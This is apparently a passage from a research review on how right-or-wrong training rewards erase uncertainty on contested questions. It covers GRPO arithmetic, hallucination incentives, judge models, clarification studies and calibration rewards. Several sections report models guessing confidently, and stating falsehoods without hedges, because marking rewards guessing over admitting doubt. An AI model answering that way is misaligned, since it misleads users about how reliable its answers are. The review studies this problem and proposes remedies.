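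Whatever spread the penalty preserves comes from the starting model, not the annotators. A model that starts at 20% for A ends at 65% under a majority key with β at 0.5, which is close to the annotators' 60% only by coincidence. With β at 1, it ends at 40%, below the annotators' 60%. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers.

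A penalty strong enough to preserve variety can also prevent learning. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests penalties from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small language model. On a task called PantryPlan, the model trained with a penalty of 0.3 had a diversity score of 0.93, compared with 0.91 before training, and found a correct answer within eight attempts 82.5% of the time. On another task, MathIR, the success rate with the same penalty was 20.7%, compared with 81.6% for a method that rehearses correct solutions from earlier in training.

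Some developers leave the penalty out. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), a paper on image generation, proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum puts all probability on the output with the highest reward, if there is only one. In RLVR, many responses share the top reward of 1, so the limit of the formula is the starting model restricted to responses that the check accepts. If the key is A, the answer B disappears, but the model keeps its original variety of ways to express A.

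*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that real models reach this limit. A network usually can't represent the restricted distribution exactly, and the approximations that succeed most often tend to repeat a few safe outputs. Training with a small β favors those approximations because success counts for more than closeness to the starting model. This prediction is qualitative and applies to small penalties. With no penalty, every mixture of accepted responses is equally good, and the objective does nothing to restore variety the model has already lost. How much of B remains depends on when training stops.

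### Spread, stated confidence and wording

Uncertainty can disappear from a model's output in three places. The first is the spread of its answers when it receives the same question many times. The second is its *stated confidence*, a probability it writes in its answer. The third is the *hedge*, wording that marks an answer as uncertain or disputed. The arithmetic so far concerns only the spread.

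A model can lose the spread in its answers or the hedging in its wording without losing both. A model that always writes "A, though about 40% of people would say B" has no spread, but it describes the disagreement correctly. Another model might answer A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, always with complete certainty. Its spread matches the annotators' split, but a reader who asks once sees no sign of dispute. Ma and colleagues found that after GRPO training on mathematics, average overconfidence had risen when measured by the probability of the generated text but had fallen when measured by the model's stated confidence.

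A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on stated confidence or hedges unless the marker (the program or model that compares the response with the key) rejects hedged answers. "A, 60% confident" and "A, 99% confident" both earn 1 when the key is A. Training can still change stated confidence and hedging by accident, because standard GRPO applies a response's advantage to every word in it. Suppose that in the group of eight, the five A's came with a stated confidence of 90% and the three B's with 60%. "90%" then receives an advantage of +0.77 and "60%" receives −1.29, although neither affected the reward. If stated confidence were unrelated to the answer, these effects would cancel out on average.

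### What a marker does with "this is disputed"

In mathematics, a marker often extracts the final answer from a set place in the response and compares it with the key. It ignores everything else, so a page of careful discussion that ends in A scores the same as "A" alone. A stricter marker, perhaps a language model told to accept only firm answers, may reject the discussion. If the key is A, the rewards are as follows.

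| Response | Marker that extracts the final answer | Marker that rejects hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | 1 | 1 |
| "People disagree about this, but A" | 1 | 0 |
| "This is disputed" | 0 | 0 |
| "B" | 0 | 0 |

Neither marker gives any credit for replying only "this is disputed", though that is arguably the most accurate reply to the 60/40 item. Suppose the key is A and a group of eight replies contains four A's, two B's and two replies of "this is disputed". The average reward is 0.5, so each A has an advantage of +1 and every other reply has −1. GRPO therefore discourages "this is disputed" as much as it discourages B, the minority answer. With sampled keys, "this is disputed" does worse than B, because B matches the key 40% of the time.

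Under the first marker, the model can hedge without losing reward by describing the disagreement and then committing to A. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore leave hedged wording in place, but they eliminate replies that decline to choose, unless a penalty or stopping training early preserves some of them.

### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. The explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The cross-entropy loss tends to keep the model calibrated, but a calibrated model must make some errors on facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

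Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong marking, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes, because declining always earns 0 and at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

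"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may place "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains factual errors. Developers choose between models partly based on these scores. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same right-or-wrong rule directly as the training reward.

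When models are ranked by accuracy alone, OpenAI's o4-mini places above the newer GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, although it made more than three times as many errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest.

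### Announcing a confidence threshold

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state the cost of errors in the question. The instructions announce a threshold t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

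c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when c exceeds t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations have used them. The newer part is to announce the penalty with each question, and to do so in the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on.

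On the 60/40 item with t = 0.75, the model's best choice depends on how the key is chosen. If the key is sampled, answering A has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does best to decline. If the key is the majority answer and the model can predict it, answering A scores 1 every time.

| Response | No penalty, sampled key | No penalty, majority key | t = 0.75, sampled key | t = 0.75, majority key |
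|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | −1.4 | −3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The threshold therefore preserves a model's doubt about which answer is in the key, but a predictable majority key leaves no such doubt. With real panels, the majority is only partly predictable. Answer A has a 68% chance of winning a vote of five, so giving that answer has an expected score of roughly −0.3. In a vote of 101, A's chance is 98% and the expected score is 0.92. A larger panel measures the disagreement more precisely, but its majority vote gives the model more reason to answer as if there were no disagreement.

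With sampled keys, a range of thresholds could recover the annotators' split. An ideal model would answer A at every threshold below 0.6 and decline at every threshold above it, so its behavior would reveal the 60% split without a stated probability. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. Against a predictable majority key, the ideal model would answer A at every threshold.

A February 2026 experiment tested announced confidence thresholds on four leading models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more SimpleQA questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four averaged below zero, so each would have scored better by declining every question. The experiment changed only the prompts, so it does not show what training with penalties for wrong answers would achieve.

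Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers conflict. It lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 under ordinary marking, but raised its average score from 0.18 to 0.30 when errors carried an announced penalty of 1. The safeguard depends on the model's answers varying. If reward training has raised a model's probability of answering A on the 60/40 item to 99.9%, the model will almost always give A twice and pass the check.

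Even where the threshold works, "I don't know" is a poor description of a contested item. A model may know exactly how the annotators split and still have to give the same reply it would give if asked for a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of correct, incorrect and "I don't know" are incomplete because they leave out hedges and clarifying questions. Their framework also excludes questions whose right answer depends on something missing from the prompt, such as whether a person who asks about phones means mobile phones or landlines.

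## What happens to models' verdicts and hedges on contested questions?

Calculating the rewards shows which way a single answer key pushes a model, but not how strongly it affects a finished model, because developers train finished models on many kinds of data with several kinds of reward. Most experiments on contested questions test finished models. In some, researchers ask a model to predict how people split. In others, they count how often it takes a side, and in a few they examine its wording for signs of doubt.

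### Predicting how annotators split

A model can favor one answer and still predict that people will disagree about it. Ni and colleagues therefore asked models directly what share of annotators would choose a given label, and gave them the guidelines the annotators had probably used. The items came from five datasets. The Gab Hate Corpus contains social media posts that annotators marked as hate speech or not. Three datasets come from GoEmotions and concern whether a post expresses positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. HelpSteer2 records which of two chatbot responses people found more helpful.

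Ni and colleagues compared pairs of models with 8, 14, 32, 70 and 671 billion parameters. Each pair had a reasoning model from DeepSeek's R1 series, which they class as an RLVR model, and a counterpart built on the same base model. They class the counterparts as products of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences between responses. The counterparts answered both directly and with *chain-of-thought*, in which they wrote out their reasoning first. Half the prompts included five example items with the annotators' shares. Five sizes, five datasets, and prompts with or without examples make 50 paired comparisons.

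Let p be the share of annotators who give the label and q the model's forecast of that share. Ni and colleagues used two measures:

- *Distributional alignment* is the average of |p − q|, so lower is better. With two answers, it equals the total variation distance that Baan and colleagues recommend.
- *Variance correlation* is the correlation across items between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). Both products are largest at 50%, so a model does well if its forecasts are closest to 50% on the items that divide people most.

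The measures can give conflicting results. A forecast of 20% for an item whose true share is 80% has exactly the right variance but is off by 60 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues applied both measures to 1,000 random items from each dataset. They applied only the first measure to a separate set of 200 highly disputed items per dataset, on which at least two annotators, and between a third and a half of the total, rejected the majority answer. On these disputed items, the RLVR models came closer to the annotators than their counterparts did in only 18% of the 50 comparisons. The figures below are the gaps on the disputed items, averaged over the five model sizes.

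| Dataset | Direct answer | Chain-of-thought | RLVR | Direct answer, with examples | Chain-of-thought, with examples | RLVR, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.284 | 0.279 | 0.286 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.236 | 0.211 | 0.232 |
| GoEmotions, positive | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| GoEmotions, negative | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.227 | 0.234 | 0.260 |
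| GoEmotions, ambiguous | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 0.283 |

The RLVR models did worse than their chain-of-thought counterparts, which also reasoned before answering, on all five datasets, both with and without examples in the prompt. Compared with counterparts that answered directly, the RLVR models did better on four of the five datasets without examples, but worse on four of the five with examples.

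None of these averages is good. The true share on disputed items always lies between a third and two thirds, so a forecast of 50% for every item would be off by at most 0.17, which beats every number in the table. The models could not know, however, that the items had been picked for disagreement. Any model whose forecasts stay near the middle will also do well on the disputed set, whether or not it can tell disputed items from undisputed ones.

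The random samples, where annotators mostly agree, gave mixed results. The RLVR models had the smaller gap in 62% of comparisons, which is marked as statistically significant in the paper's main table but described as not significant in the text. They had the better variance correlation in 40%, which is not significant. One possible explanation for all three results is that RLVR models make more extreme forecasts in general, which helps on the many items with near agreement and hurts on the few that split people. The Gab posts show this pattern. Without examples in the prompt, the RLVR models' average gap on random posts was 0.177, compared with 0.203 for chain-of-thought, but on disputed posts it was 0.222, compared with 0.207. The evidence that RLVR models are too one-sided on disputed items is therefore stronger than the evidence that they cannot identify such items.

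Reasoning itself did not cause the problem. Among the counterparts, chain-of-thought reduced the gap in 72% of comparisons on random items and 70% on disputed ones. Ni and colleagues also made the RLVR models reason longer by replacing the marker that ends their reasoning with "Wait", but this did not significantly change the gap on disputed items.

Ni and colleagues also estimated the split among annotators by prompting the model ten times for the most likely human label and using the frequency of each answer as the forecast. On disputed items, asking the model for the share directly gave a forecast closer to the annotators' split in 98% of comparisons. Variation in a model's repeated answers is therefore a poor measure of how well it can estimate disagreement when asked.

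### What the reasoning transcripts contain

To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read the reasoning for 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different forecasts. Half the items had high disagreement and half had low. In 85% of cases, R1 focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everybody would apply them the same way, while V3 considered how people with different backgrounds might react. If a post contained no slurs, profanity or other offensive language, R1 typically concluded that all annotators would label it harmless. One such post gloated over the reaction of "the left" to a Supreme Court retirement.

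This plausibly explains how a model arrives at a one-sided forecast. R1 seems to have assumed that every annotator on the panel would follow the guidelines exactly, much as a program checks an answer against a key. But the sample comes from one pair of models and from items chosen because the two diverged, so the 85% cannot be read as a rate for ordinary items. Written reasoning may also omit part of what determines the forecast.

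### Did the reward cause the difference?

Ni and colleagues suggest that optimising a model for verifiable, deterministic answers makes it worse at capturing several debatable ones. Their comparison does not establish that cause, because the paired models differ in much more than the reward.

Only the largest of the five RLVR models, DeepSeek-R1, went through large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made the other four by supervised fine-tuning of smaller models on text that R1 had generated. They may have inherited R1's tendencies, but that step used no right-or-wrong reward. The comparison is also less clear because Tulu 3.1, the counterpart with 8 billion parameters, received RLVR in its final stage of training. Ni and colleagues chose it because Meta's own model of that size refused to classify hate speech.

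The instructions differed too. In the published example, both versions of the prompt mention that annotators may disagree, but only the chain-of-thought version calls for careful reasoning focused on how clear or ambiguous the post is. The RLVR models received the direct-answer version, which calls for only the percentage. Sampling also differed, with the counterparts giving their single most probable forecast and the RLVR models producing theirs with some randomness, as DeepSeek recommends. Random variation in a forecast tends to widen its average gap.

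Even with perfectly matched models, the experiment would not test the mechanism derived for the 60/40 item. R1's verifiable rewards came largely from mathematics and programming, where the answer key is rarely in dispute, so they never taught R1 to choose A over B on a hateful or borderline post. If they made R1 more one-sided about such posts, the habit must have carried over from other tasks. Rewarding a model for matching a majority key on contested items tests the mechanism more directly, and in one such comparison the reward worsened the model's fit to human answers.

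The larger RLVR models tended to have smaller gaps on disputed items in four of the five datasets, with or without examples in the prompt. R1 is the largest model and the only one that received large-scale reinforcement learning, so it might be expected to break this trend if that training were the main cause of the gaps. Five models are too few to be conclusive, and large-scale reinforcement learning could still widen the gaps while greater size partly offsets the effect.

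### Better confidence in the answer, worse forecasts of the split

Separate evidence seems to point the other way. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets covering general knowledge, mathematics and other academic subjects, and rated their confidence in each answer using ten bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

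Ni and colleagues also compare one of the pairs, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the two were about equally accurate, at 73% and 72%, but the reasoning model had an ECE of 0.042 and the non-reasoning model 0.129. The non-reasoning model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands. In the three exceptions among the 36, the non-reasoning model was better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues trace this to the multiple-choice format. Non-reasoning models tended to report 95% confidence when their answer appeared among the options and 85% when it did not, so two bands were enough to partly separate their right answers from their wrong ones.

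The improvement came from how the models reason. Their confidence became more accurate as they reasoned, and their calibration worsened when Yoon and colleagues removed steps such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. Non-reasoning models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way. In one transcript, the model answers with the Athenian statesman Cleisthenes. Its confidence falls when it considers Pericles and rises again after it rejects him.

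Both findings can hold because they concern different forecasts. Yoon and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer matches the key. They used questions with one correct answer, and one of their question sets deliberately excludes ambiguous questions. Ni and colleagues asked what share of people would give an answer. A model can be perfectly calibrated to a majority key and still misjudge that share, as in the 60/40 item. Ni and colleagues call the two abilities orthogonal, but neither experiment measured how they vary together, so it is safer to call them different.

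The same reasoning step may help with one forecast and hurt the other. Considering an alternative and then rejecting it is useful when only one statesman fits the question. But when people disagree about whether a post is hateful, the rejected alternative may be what 40% of annotators think. This would reconcile the results, but nobody has yet shown it by tracking how a model's forecasts of disagreement change as it reasons.

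### Clinical questions that divide experts

Medicine has long used the *script concordance test* to assess judgements on which experts differ. Each question describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new piece of information. The clinician rates how much this information should change their view, typically on a scale from much less likely to much more likely, with "no change" in the middle. A panel of experts answers the same questions, and a response usually earns credit in proportion to the number of panelists who chose it, with full credit for the most popular one. If 60% of the panel chooses answer A and 40% chooses answer B, A earns 1 point and B earns 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

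This rule penalises a minority view less than a right-or-wrong key does, but a model still scores best by always giving the most popular answer. The rule also penalises extreme answers heavily. If six of ten experts choose "slightly more likely" and four choose "no change", an answer of "much more likely" earns nothing.

McCoy and colleagues assembled 750 such questions from ten medical datasets and published the results in *NEJM AI* in 2025. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of ten models, according to *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, PcMED Project's summary of the study.

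| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

The comparison groups were 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. Reasoning models matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. These models also used the ends of the scale too often and missed cases where the new information should have changed nothing.

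It is less clear whether training for reasoning causes this. In the preprint of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored 63.6% and o1-preview 58.5%, the reverse of their usual order on medical benchmarks. But o3, which scored highest in the published version, is also a reasoning model. No two of these models differ only in their reasoning training, and a low score can reflect poor clinical knowledge as well as overconfidence. The overuse of extreme answers is better evidence of overconfidence, because a model that merely lacked knowledge could have chosen the middle of the scale.

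*Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* compared models with a panel that voted on early breast cancer treatments at the 2025 St. Gallen conference. The models' first choices matched the panel's on 54% to 64% of questions. When the top two choices counted, agreement rose to between 77% and 89% on questions with more than two options. Many apparent errors were therefore near misses, which a key with one answer per question would count as mistakes.

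Measuring how often a model picks the most popular choice does not test whether it can recognize that experts are divided. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels* comes closer to testing this. It used pathology questions from a *Delphi study*, in which a panel rates statements over several rounds to find out where it agrees. The 24 experts reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions and remained divided on 39. The researchers then put each question to three older models with five different prompts, and applied the same criterion for agreement to the five ratings. At the highest of three randomness settings, GPT-4's ratings met the criterion on 131 of the 141 settled questions (93%) and 37 of the 39 divided ones (95%). Llama 3's ratings met it on 126 and 36, respectively.

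One model can be expected to agree with itself more often than 24 people agree with each other, so the useful comparison is between the two groups of questions. The models' answers varied no more on the questions that divided the experts than on the others, which means their consistency did not indicate whether the experts agreed. This matches Ni and colleagues' finding that repeated answers reveal little about human disagreement.

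Models can also fail to distinguish agreed points from contested ones because they approve of too much. In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues compared models with an international consensus on what surgeons should report about an operation. The models ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts, but they favored positive ratings so strongly that their ratings did not reliably separate the items the experts had endorsed from those they had contested. The size of this bias depended partly on how the researchers asked for the ratings.

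Newer models do better on clinical reasoning in general. When Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested models on its own measure, Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest at 78%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest at 64%. That measure is not a script concordance test, so the gain does not show that newer models are better at handling questions that divide expert panels.

### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

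A model's verdict on a question can change with the role it is given. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gathered about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two defensible answers. The questions cover moral dilemmas, ambiguous cases of cause and effect, short stories with two possible explanations, matters of taste, unsolved scientific questions, public controversies and cultural norms. Examples include whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music and whether there are parallel universes. Where annotators' votes were available, the researchers generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% of the votes.

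The five models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 in two sizes, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. Each served as answerer, judge and debater, and the judge role had two versions.

| Role | Task | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Answerer | Agree, disagree or call the question debatable | "Debatable" or an equivalent reply |
| Judge of a pair | Choose the better of two short texts that defend opposite sides | A tie |
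| Judge of single texts | Score each text separately from 0 to 10 | Equal scores |
| Debater | Two copies of the model argue for three rounds and a third copy chooses the winner | A tie |

The models were generally most neutral when answering questions, especially on controversies, matters of taste and unsolved questions. When judging pairs, every model was less neutral on every dataset. The models were also less neutral in almost all debates, although the Llama models became more neutral on a few kinds of question. The pattern was less consistent when the models judged single texts. They still took sides on controversies, taste and unsolved questions, but they gave equal scores more often on the ambiguous stories.

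Some of the drop may come from how it was measured. A judge's preference for one text doesn't necessarily show that it favors that side, since the instructions mention helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges did take the quality and presentation of the reasoning into account. If one text is better than the other, a tie would be strange even on an open question. Ties are also more likely when texts are scored from 0 to 10 than from 0 to 100.

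Quality cannot explain everything, though. When Radharapu and colleagues swapped the debating models for others, the judge's neutrality hardly changed. The judges also showed recognisable leanings. They often chose the option that saved more lives in moral dilemmas, and they tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed evidence, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. On matters of taste, they favoured watching sport on television because it is convenient.

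For the datasets with human votes, the more decisive judges were further from the spread of human answers. This is partly due to how the questions were chosen, since a judge that always declared a tie would do well on items selected for near-even splits. The ten datasets also differ in how contested their questions are. Six have no recorded distribution of human answers, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that people may disagree about whether a question is open at all, such as whether Adam and Eve existed.

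The answering models' neutrality also depends on the prompt. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o often chose a side unless the prompt explicitly offered a neutral option. Radharapu and colleagues added that option to every role to give the models the best chance of using it, but a user who simply asks a contested question doesn't offer it.

### From a judge's verdict to another model's training

These leanings matter for training because developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters. A judge model compares or scores another model's responses, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred responses more likely. The judge's verdict then serves as an answer key, even if nobody wrote one.

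The effect on the 60/40 item follows from how Radharapu and colleagues score verdicts, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. If the judge always declares a tie between A and B, both earn 0.5, and the reward doesn't change the model's mix of answers. If the judge always prefers A, the rewards are 1 and 0, as under a majority key. If it declares a tie nine times in ten and prefers A the tenth time, A earns 0.55 on average and B earns 0.45. The expected reward is still highest when the model always answers A, so a mostly neutral judge with a slight lean trains the model toward that answer too, only more slowly than a decisive judge does.

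Human disagreement does not affect this process. A judge that leans towards B on the 60/40 item would train the second model towards the minority answer. If several developers use the same judge, their models could share its leanings.

Radharapu and colleagues did not train any models, so it is an open question how strongly judges' verdicts pass on to the models trained on them. Their judges also saw only texts that each defended one side. In real training, one candidate response might explain that people disagree, and a judge that rewards depth could rate it above the one-sided responses. The risk of passing on a verdict is greatest when every candidate takes a side or the judge's instructions require a direct answer.

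*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that the human preference data used in RLHF was biased against text that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reported that reward models trained on human preferences favored responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. A program that extracts the final answer ignores hedges, but these reward models respond to the wording, so training can remove a hedge without changing the answer.

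### How often do wrong answers carry a hedge?

Most research on verbal confidence asks the model how sure it is. Ordinary users rarely ask, so they see only the hedges a model adds unprompted. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted these hedges in the answers of five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They put 142 factual questions to each model in two forms, one complete and one missing the main referent. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

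Across both forms, 75.3% of the wrong answers carried no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The raters counted phrases such as "I think" or "might" as hedges, but not "likely" or "generally". They put answers with those words in a middle category with plain statements. That category held 73.2% of the wrong answers, and only 2.1% used emphatic words such as "definitely", so the typical wrong answer was a plain statement.

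The models were wrong more often when they hedged. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. But hedging was a weak sign of error. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, a reader going by the wording would pick out the wrong one only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

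These questions mostly had settled answers, so the numbers measure ordinary overconfidence. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. In a supplementary analysis closer to contested questions, Sadi and colleagues gave the same models 100 opinion questions, again in a complete and an incomplete form. Raters judged 67.8% of the answers to the complete questions to be balanced, but only 27.0% of the answers to the incomplete ones. This fits the neutrality that Radharapu and colleagues saw in answerers. Models seem to present both sides when a question clearly describes a controversy, and to do so much less often when the controversy is less clear. However, the analysis was exploratory, and removing part of an opinion question may also remove the two sides that a balanced answer needs.

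### Choosing one reading without mentioning it

A question with a missing referent is contested only in the sense that competent people would read it differently and so answer it differently. A single follow-up question would settle the matter. Such questions are still a useful test because it is easy to recognise a good reply, in which the model asks what the user means or states the reading it has assumed.

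The models in Sadi and colleagues' study asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions. They attempted the rest, and 52% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. They hedged only slightly more often in wrong answers to incomplete questions (27%) than in wrong answers to complete ones (22%), a difference that could be chance. In only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%), the models said what they assumed the question referred to or pointed out the missing context.

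*Why Don't You Know?* found that models asked for clarification even less often. Its researchers wrote 539 factual questions with one answer each, removed a key detail from every question, and had people check that the incomplete versions could not be answered. A model asked which Indo-Aryan language, "mainly spoken in that region", has official recognition in India should ask which region is meant. GPT-4.1 answered 94.8% of the complete questions correctly but never asked for clarification of the incomplete ones. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B never asked either. Qwen 2.5 14B asked in 0.7% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 3.5%.

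The prompt partly explains why the rates of clarifying questions were near zero, compared with the third that Sadi and colleagues observed. It demanded a short, one-sentence answer and nothing else, which left little room for a question. The near-zero rates show how easily a format can suppress clarification, but they are not good evidence of how the models behave in open conversation.

Prompting some of the models for a probability revealed uncertainty that their answers did not show. After each answer, the researchers asked the model separately for the probability that the answer was correct. They then tested how well different uncertainty scores identified the answers that a cautious user should discard, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On a mixture of complete and incomplete questions, Qwen 2.5 14B's stated probability scored 0.53, compared with 0.44 for the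 best of fifteen alternatives, most of which were based on the probabilities of the model's words or the consistency of its answers. Stated probability was also the best method for Llama 3.3 70B, which had answered every incomplete question without requesting clarification.

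## Does rewarding stated probabilities keep the uncertainty?

A right-or-wrong reward is the same whatever probability the model states, so training gives the model no reason to make that number accurate. The direct remedy is to make the reward depend on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

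reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 if the answer matches the key and 0 otherwise. The first term is the ordinary right-or-wrong reward and the second subtracts the Brier score. A right answer earns 1 at full confidence, 0.75 at 50% and nothing at zero confidence. A wrong answer earns nothing at zero confidence, −0.25 at 50% and −1 at full confidence.

### Why honest confidence earns the most

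Damani and colleagues prove that the model does best to state its true chance of matching the key, and to choose the answer with the highest such chance. Both results follow from a short calculation. If an answer has a probability p of matching the key, then

expected reward = p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so stating p honestly is best for any given answer. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the best answer is the one most likely to match the key, just as it would be without the Brier term.

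Other proper scoring rules can fail on the choice of answer. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest report has an expected reward of

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is negative whenever p is below about 0.65. A model can always earn 0 instead by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and stating zero confidence, because its forecast of failure is then perfect. The model is still honest about its confidence, but it has stopped trying to answer.

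Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this. For every stated confidence p, the penalty when the answer is right minus the penalty when it is wrong must not exceed the reward for being right. For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough. The published proof contains sign errors, but the condition is correct.

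### RLCR on the 60/40 item

The effect on a contested item depends on how the developers made the key.

| Response | Expected reward, sampled key | Reward, majority key |
|---|---|---|
| A at 100% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| A at 60% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| B at 40% | 0.16 | −0.16 |
| B at 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the key is sampled from the annotators' answers, the best response is A at 60%, which earns an average reward of 0.36. The model still does best by answering A every time, so its answers lose their variety as they do under a right-or-wrong reward, but the stated probability now preserves the annotators' split. When the key is predictably the majority answer, the best response is A at 100%. RLCR therefore restores the model's uncertainty about the key, which reflects the disagreement among people only if the key varies as their answers do.

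Keys from small panels fall in between. The best probability to report is always the chance that the key is A, which is the same number that supervised training teaches. For separate panels of five, it is about 68%.

Even with a sampled key, a reader can't tell whether "A, 60%" reflects disagreement among annotators or a fact the model only half remembers. Showing the disagreement takes a further step, such as having the model list several answers with a probability for each, or rewarding it for matching the share of annotators who chose each answer.

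One experiment by Damani and colleagues has the structure of a sampled key, although they did not train on contested items. They gave each of five options a hidden probability, showed the model up to five random draws, and asked it to predict the next one. A model trained with RLCR was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02, so RLCR can teach a model to state accurate probabilities for a random outcome. The task was easier than judging a contested comment in one respect, because the prompt usually included draws from the distribution, while a model that reads a borderline comment has to infer the split from the text.

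### Results on factual questions and mathematics

The main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with GRPO on 20,000 of these questions. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have to guess. They tested the model on HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present and on six other datasets.

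| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

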